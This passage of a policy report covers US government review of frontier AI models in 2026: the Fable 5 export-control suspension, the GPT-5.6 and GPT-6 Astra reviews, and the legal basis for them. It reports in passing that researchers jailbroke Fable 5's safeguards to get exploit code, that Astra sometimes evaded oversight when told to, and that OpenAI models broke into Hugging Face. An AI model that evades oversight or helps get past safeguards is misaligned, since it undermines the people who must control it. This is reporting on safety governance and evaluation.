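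The other view is that the move could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This view has some merit, because an evaluation is of little use if the people deciding on a release never read it. Transformer argues that the administration had been able to sideline the centre, and that American model testing had little influence on outcomes.

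The centre's independence was also already limited before the move, since it answered to a member of Trump's cabinet and the White House had removed one of its directors. The move still matters because it removes a layer of officials who might have objected to political pressure. The promised benefits are less certain, since the Associated Press reported only that funding might increase. Resuming publication would be an easy way to answer the critics and would not require reversing the move.

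### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy and reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, and David Sacks takes part from outside government.

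Under its reported charter, the force has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Its announced duties do not include testing models, designating them or deciding on their release.

The force's members could still influence reviews indirectly. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Michael and Hegseth, who wanted tighter restrictions in the spring, work at the department that includes the NSA. Reviewers could also end up applying any standards the force recommends.

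On October 9 the force told developers that they must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The legal basis for this requirement is unclear, because under its reported charter the force is still to examine whether the law should require such reports.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a national security matter, to be decided in secret at the executive's discretion. He thinks this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testers would still have if the administration also encouraged companies to build internal evaluation teams or hire outside ones. Company auditors can add capacity that CAISSI lacks, but the companies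 choose them and can limit what they see.

### American testing before British testing

Which government tests a model first became a diplomatic question in September 2026. UK AISI had routinely tested leading American models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Early that month its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

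On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that ONCD had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported that a senior American official explained the request by saying "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted time to secure American systems before partners received the models.

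This was a natural extension of the June order if officials count an allied government as a trusted partner. It is harder to assess the claim that this had always been the policy. British testers got GPT-6 Astra before release, so either American agencies had finished with it first or officials had not applied the policy to that model.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Anthropic appeared to be complying, since it had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation for this. Anthropic may have been following the request, or it may have decided on its own to limit access.

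The British government played down the dispute. It said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. The timing was awkward, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety.

The policy also had a drawback for the United States, because it kept out a well-funded group of British testers while American agencies, including a centre with an eighth of the group's budget, carried out their reviews. The British testers could buy ordinary access once a model went on sale, but by then the developer could no longer fix what they found before release. Letting both governments test at once would avoid this, but it would give more people access to an unreleased model.

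According to The Straits Times, the Telegraph reported on October 11 that the US administration had withdrawn its request, so developers could again share models with the institute before release. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

His example does not show whether access had fully returned, because Google had already introduced Argon on October 1 and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list all the models under evaluation. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he was confident British testing would continue, but that he told reporters a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute's access still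 depends on voluntary agreements, and American officials could make the same request again when the next model is ready.

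## What happened to the first models under review?

Officials handled the first models without settled rules because agencies were still writing the framework. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 later in June. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, is the first model known to have gone to the government after agencies finished the framework.

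### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: three days on the market

Anthropic released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against misuse, particularly for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

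The government had already tested Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, though British testers made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic did not say how many of those hours were the government's, or whether federal testers had objected to the launch.

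At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. Using export control powers, the department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

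The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

A bulletin from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that even businesses with only American staff could lose service, because their sales or programming tools might send requests to Fable 5 automatically. The rule on foreign employees also had a drawback for the government, since controls of this kind could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

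### How serious was the bypass?

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

David Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or take the model down, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Sacks also said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety.

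Anthropic called the finding narrow and the flaws minor. In its June 12 statement, it said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic did not address Sacks's claim that it had refused a request to act, either then or in its longer account on June 30.

By the end of June, Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

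The two sides may also have disagreed about what counts as a failure. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block plainly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that were probably harmless. It calls this last group a safety margin, and made it much wider than in any earlier launch. A bypass that works only on requests in the margin gets the model to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but gives an attacker little help.

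Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor. Officials had reason to be more concerned, because only those safeguards kept the public from using hacking skills equal to those of Mythos 5. If one outside team could get past them within days of launch, another might find a more dangerous way around them.

Anthropic has better evidence than Sacks about what Amazon had demonstrated. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from attackers achieved very little. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could check. Sacks's description has no such technical detail.

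Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. Rozenshtein writes that, from Anthropic's side, the case could look like an overreaction or a campaign of punishment. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which weakened the idea that they were singling out Anthropic.

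Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier releases, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness.

### What ended the suspension

Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence and working on a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

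Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had stopped publishing reports on its model reviews that month, so the public learned of this favourable judgement from Anthropic itself. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it's hard to see why the original safeguards justified such a long suspension.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the work had produced "significant progress" and that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). His letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. Its users were organisations that Anthropic had selected, while the dispute was about whether the public could get past the protections on Fable 5.

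The government lifted the controls on both models on the evening of Tuesday, June 30, and customers could use Fable 5 again on Wednesday, July 1. Accounts differ on the length of the suspension because the controls lasted 18 days, the figure in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), but the public was without Fable 5 for 19 days.

Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations. After the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

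The directive was about foreign nationals, but the fix Anthropic described was a better filter, and users around the world regained access to Fable 5. Axios noted that it was unclear what the company had done about the department's concern over foreign access. The outcome suggests that officials were mainly worried about the safeguards, and that banning access by nationality was the quickest tool they had.

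Anthropic also made promises for future models. It would give designated agencies earlier access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. Its technical staff would work alongside the government's testers. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government research. These promises resemble the arrangement in the June order, but Anthropic made them from a weak negotiating position, while its models were offline or just returning.

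Another proposal, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, was a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might still have disagreed with the company about the score, but both would have been using the same measures.

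### GPT-5.6: a month of previews and a limited launch

OpenAI's discussions with the government began before the trouble over Fable 5. The company had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the model launched, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

On June 24, Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. The next day, news broke that officials wanted a limited launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* cited a source who said ONCD and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.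 With Mythos Preview, officials had reportedly intervened only after the launch.

The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the flagship version, is competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text. However, when OpenAI tried Sol on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its internal rules.

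The government's own test was not due until August, so in June officials had to decide case by case what "Mythos-like" meant.

On Friday, June 26, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. The limits applied to the cheaper versions, Terra and Luna, as well as to Sol. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so limiting Terra may have denied customers a lower price more than a new ability. But all three versions did much better on a hacking benchmark when they had more time to reason, which gave officials some reason to treat them as a group.

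### How the first customers were approved

Accounts of the approval process differ in emphasis. OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Axios reported that the government had approved the companies, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered launch but not a check on every customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback.

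All three descriptions can be true if negative feedback was enough to keep a company off the list. None of them mentions a customer that officials turned down, so it is unclear whether the government shaped the group or mostly accepted OpenAI's choices. Critics were also concerned that the process had no published criteria and no appeal. A company that did not get access could not find out whether OpenAI or the government had left it out.

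OpenAI went along with the request but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It agreed to the limits because it thought they offered the best route to a general release within weeks. Altman had told staff much the same in a memo.

CAISI carried out further tests during the limited launch. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, a source told Mitchell. The restrictions overlapped with two more weeks of tests by human specialists that OpenAI had planned to do anyway before the general release, so it is difficult to tell how much the government delayed GPT-5.6's release to the public.

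On Tuesday, July 7, Mitchell reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a general launch. A White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary. Late that night OpenAI announced that all three versions would launch on Thursday, July 9.

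Many readers would still have thought the government had given permission. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) repeated the report that the White House had "cleared" the launch. Lutnick had used similar language a week earlier, when he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" was more fitting there, because Anthropic could not legally restore foreign access until the department lifted its controls, while OpenAI was under no such order.

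The official's denial is therefore defensible as a description of OpenAI's legal position, but it leaves out how the launch proceeded. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, gave them its partners' names, and announced the general release after CAISI's tests. When OpenAI received the request, its main competitor's best models were offline because of a government directive, so it would have had good reason to worry about the consequences of refusing.

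The timing was close to what the June order envisages. The government had about a month of previews, and selected partners then had the model for 13 days before the public did. This nearly matches the shorter calendar for the invented Juniper model. The government may not have spent the whole month testing, however, because OpenAI's early contacts with officials included meetings and briefings, and it is not public when CAISI first had its own access to the model.

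### GPT-6 Astra: the first known review after the framework

OpenAI seems to have chosen Astra as the test case before the framework was ready. In late July, it showed Astra to senators and administration officials as the first model that would go through the review, according to a report by The Information summarised in Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI previewed "Astra," a multi-agent model family, to US senators*.

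On August 7, three days after the White House briefed companies on the finished framework, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model at this level as one that can either create working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

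OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes several weeks of delay to the company's work on safeguards. Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also cited the pause in training after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. Neither explanation mentions the federal review, so there is no sign that it delayed the release. Agencies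 may have tested Astra while OpenAI was working on the safeguards.

Forlini also reported that the US government was in the first group of testers with full access to Astra's hacking abilities, alongside organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not name these organisations. This differs slightly from the order, under which the government gets the model before other partners. Officials may have had an earlier period alone with Astra, but OpenAI's description of the group does not establish this.

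Altman confirmed the review in an interview published on September 3. He called it a "productive process" and said of taking part, "we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He thought working closely with the American and British testing institutes would become more important as models improved.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, which supports cyber defence. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The partner phase was therefore much shorter than the 13 days for GPT-5.6, although OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous. This may be partly because the versions given to both the partners and the later users blocked the most advanced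 hacking work, so the wider release did not give the public Astra's full abilities.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the government had not identified anything the company needed to change. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) warns against treating this as clearance, because the order gives officials no power to grant or refuse approval. Brockman's statement is also hard to interpret without knowing what agencies tested. They may have been satisfied with safeguards that OpenAI had spent weeks improving, or they may have seen their job as learning about the model rather than recommending changes.

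OpenAI found problems with Astra that a reviewer might have wanted to raise. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, says that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade oversight when testers instructed it to. The overview also reports that Astra was more likely to respect security restrictions, and describes extra monitoring for users' tasks. It does not mention the federal review, so it doesn't show whether agencies considered these problems.

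### How long did the Astra review take?

Neither Altman nor Brockman said in the published accounts how long the review lasted, but other dates set an upper limit. The framework document that the government later listed in court is dated July 31, and partners received Astra on September 3, so a review under the finished framework could have lasted at most 34 days. If agencies began testing only after August 7, when OpenAI described such tests as still to come, they had at most 27 days.

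These are upper limits, and the actual review may have been much shorter. Officials could also have used the model before July 31 under OpenAI's existing agreement with CAISI. If so, their total time with Astra could exceed 34 days, even though the review under the framework did not.

More is public about some of the outside tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, covers evaluations by UK AISI, the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Irregular, a security company that tested Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Outsiders can use such figures to judge how far the model had advanced. Altman and Brockman gave no comparable details when they spoke about the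 federal review, and both were promoting a new product at the time.

### The autumn releases

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models on October 1. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Federal testers probably saw at least some of these models early. CAISI has agreements with all three developers that cover testing before release, and a senior official said in September that American agencies were supposed to test every new frontier model before the British institute did.

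A general agreement does not show that agencies tested a particular model. Anthropic's June promise applied to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so the company could reasonably decide that a smaller or cheaper model did not qualify. It is harder to tell whether an update such as Fable 5.2 would.

The September policy is not firm evidence either, since it is unclear how consistently officials applied it before they reportedly dropped it in October. A developer's own tests are also separate from a government review. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers the company's assessments of biological and chemical risks, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Careful assessments would help federal testers, but they are not evidence that the testers examined the model or agreed with the results.

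CBS News noted in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part. A model released without any announcement of testing could therefore have had a full 30-day review or none at all. Outsiders also can't work out how often developers use the scheme, which would be one of the simplest measures of whether a voluntary system is working.

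A developer could supply the missing information in a few lines of a system card by naming the agency, giving the first and last days of access, identifying which version the testers received, and stating whether it changed anything as a result. None of these details would expose the classified benchmark. They would also let readers distinguish between a briefing, a test of the safeguards and a full examination of the model, which companies and officials have tended to describe in similar terms.

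### Dates and outcomes

In the table, "undisclosed" means that the developer confirmed some government testing but did not give its exact length. "Not established" means that it is unclear whether US agencies tested the model before release and whether the developer disclosed any such testing. All dates are in 2026.

| Model | Release | Days of government review before release | Later restrictions | Outcome |
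|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Public on June 9 | Undisclosed; testing took place in the weeks before launch | Export controls for 18 days; no public access for 19 | Back on July 1 with a new classifier |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners on June 9 | Undisclosed; same underlying model as Fable 5 | 14 days until partial approval on June 26; controls ended after 18 | Back for a set of US organisations, with wider access to follow |
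| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies on June 26; public on July 9 | About a month of previews; days of actual testing undisclosed | 13 days of limited access at the government's request | General release after more tests by CAISI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations on September 3; paying users to follow within days | Undisclosed; at most 34 under the finished framework | None reported from the government; OpenAI limited advanced hacking uses | Government asked for no changes, according to OpenAI |
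| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Not established | Not established | Released |
| Gemini 4 | First model on October 1 | Not established | Not established | Released |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Not established | Not established | Released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Not established | Not established | Released |

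## Is the review voluntary, and what legal powers stand behind it?

The order's clause against compulsory licensing limits only section 3, so agencies keep the powers they have under other laws. A developer that declines a review does not violate the order but could still face action under those laws.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those statutes, an export control law, to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Jeffrey Kessler runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. At a House hearing in July, a congressman questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. So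 the legal strength of those tools matters even to companies that have not received a letter from BIS.

### How export controls reached an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Technology includes information, such as a chip design. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in California gives a controlled design to a French colleague who has no green card, the design counts as exported to France.

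BIS normally adds items to a published control list. It can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. BIS has sent Nvidia such letters about chips for China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, these letters usually concern specific customers and often come before a public rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national anywhere, which Just Security called unprecedented.

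The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The department also threatened criminal and civil penalties, Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. An internet address gives only a rough location, and one business account can serve staff from a dozen countries. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. With such data, a company could obey a future letter without cutting off its American customers, and officials would then be under less pressure to lift the ban quickly.

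### The two grounds Commerce gave

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

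The letter applied to the whole world, although the military intelligence regulation applies to named countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the worldwide scope odd and points out that Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown gives the department some credit, because public reports of the models' hacking ability give it a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Officials could add that a Chinese agent might open an account from Canada or Germany, but that would justify careful checks on foreign customers more easily than a ban on all of them.

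The difficulty with the emerging-technology section is that the Act requires interagency review and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had followed this process. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), also covered the technical evidence and whether other models had the same abilities.

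Kessler told the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That may be a good answer for the military intelligence regulation, but it does not settle whether Commerce could also rely on the emerging-technology section without the process the members of Congress described.

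Kessler also said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations are CAISI's responsibility. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true if CAISI reached that view only after the letter, but the government has not published an assessment showing what it knew on June 12.

### Does the law cover weights, answers or remote use?

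The legal case depends on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein argues that the model's weights are the easiest to fit into the law, because whoever has a copy has the technology itself. But Fable's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so customers never receive them. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. It could justify the part of the letter that covers those employees, but not the ban on customers.

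The government has also abandoned its only standing control that specifically covered model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of some advanced models to the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, then rescinded it in a regulation that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS could still send letters about particular models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category of the control list, so that all developers would know which models concern the agency.

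Export law gives the government less control over open-weight models. The regulations exempt widely disseminated software, so once a developer has published the weights, BIS has little left to license. BIS could try to stop publication, but it would face a stronger free speech objection than it does with a model on a private server.

A second possibility is that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A working exploit, or instructions for writing one, might qualify if that other item is controlled. The advantage of this approach for the government is that a customer certainly receives the answer.

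But Commerce required a licence for the models, not for particular kinds of answer, and Mayer Brown notes that Commerce never identified the controlled items the models would supposedly help develop or use. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a dangerous answer does not exist until someone asks for it, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. Most people also use Fable for harmless work. Rozenshtein concludes that a complete ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and whether they could was the factual question in dispute.

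The ban on customers therefore rests mostly on a third theory, that using the model remotely is itself an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud services in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. It treated remote use of software as outside the export rules if the customer receives no technology or source code, and a person who sends Fable a question sees only the reply.

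Commerce could answer that remote users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. With great effort, a skilled person can reconstruct some of a program's human-readable source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's replies one.

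The comparison is imperfect because distillation can transfer the skills that worry officials, and on a large scale. But this is a better argument for changing the law than for interpreting the current text as granting the power.

### Why the House voted for a new power

Congress had already been considering such a change. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The bill was mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that, under the House text, officials would first have to determine that an item's use could pose a serious risk to national security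 or foreign policy.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, points out that the bill could also affect remote use of AI models. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

Critics of the June letter ask why the House would grant Commerce a power it already had. The vote is good evidence of how legislators understood the law, but it isn't conclusive. Congress sometimes passes bills to remove doubt about an existing power, and one chamber's vote does not change what the 2018 Act means.

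In November BIS issued its own rule on remote access to chips without waiting for the bill to pass. The bureau had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now says its rules have prohibited renting such computing power to Chinese companies since 2023.

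The new rule shows that the government is reading its powers more broadly, but it gives limited support to the letter to Anthropic. The rule places conditions on advanced chips that companies export to data centres. With Fable, Commerce treated a foreigner's question as an export even though the weights and servers could stay in the United States.

### What lawyers object to, and how the government can reply

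Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued over the directive on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop.

Such cases are hard to win because the Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. A company usually has to show that officials went beyond their statutory powers or violated the Constitution, not just that a decision was badly reasoned.

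A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read unclear statutory language as granting a vast power. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The power to shut off a general-purpose technology worldwide is arguably that vast. The government could reply that Congress deliberately wrote export law broadly, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess its assessment of a security threat. This reply is stronger on whether Fable was dangerous than on whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

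The free speech objection goes back to the 1990s, when the digital rights group EFF challenged export controls on encryption software. That litigation helped establish that computer code can be speech under the First Amendment. EFF argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns, and that controls that a single official can impose on a single company are especially open to abuse. It accepts that serious cyber risks might justify limited rules if they are rational and even-handed.

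Commerce could respond that it was restricting a tool that writes working attacks, not the expression of ideas. But its letter covered all uses of Fable, including translation and essay writing, which makes that defence harder to sustain.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out a practical argument for acting first. If officials believe foreigners could use a jailbreak to obtain dangerous abilities, they can stop access immediately and examine the technical merits afterwards. This is a reasonable case for a suspension of a few days, because a disclosed hacking method can spread within hours. The case weakens as the ban continues, because officials then have time to write down their evidence and consult other departments.

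Other laws gave officials few better options. Treasury sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", so a ban on a model that produces text could conflict with that exemption. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that no single law squarely supported the directive. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the framework at least plausible on its face. The two views are compatible, since export law can plausibly cover model weights without covering every question a foreigner asks the model.

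### What the Defense Production Act could require

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, against Anthropic, which would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Act contains several powers of very different strength.

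Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information. Biden used it to impose a reporting duty in 2023, and a later President could use it again to obtain test results. Title I is stronger. It lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers', and this use is well established. It also has language about making companies accept contracts and about allocating goods and services on whatever conditions the President considers necessary. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War.

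The priority power is hard to apply to a pre-release review because an unreleased model is not yet on sale. The regulations let companies reject orders for items they do not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. The allocation power might support an order about who receives a model first, but courts would have to extend a law written for steel and copper. Forcing a developer to retrain a model would be even harder to defend, because it looks like a demand for a new product and might compel the company to express values it rejects.

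Congress had extended the Defense Production Act through September 2026, and the administration was still invoking it in October. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* describes a plan to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production. Paying companies under the Act, as that plan did, is legally much easier than forcing an AI developer to hand over a model.

### The "supply chain risk" cases

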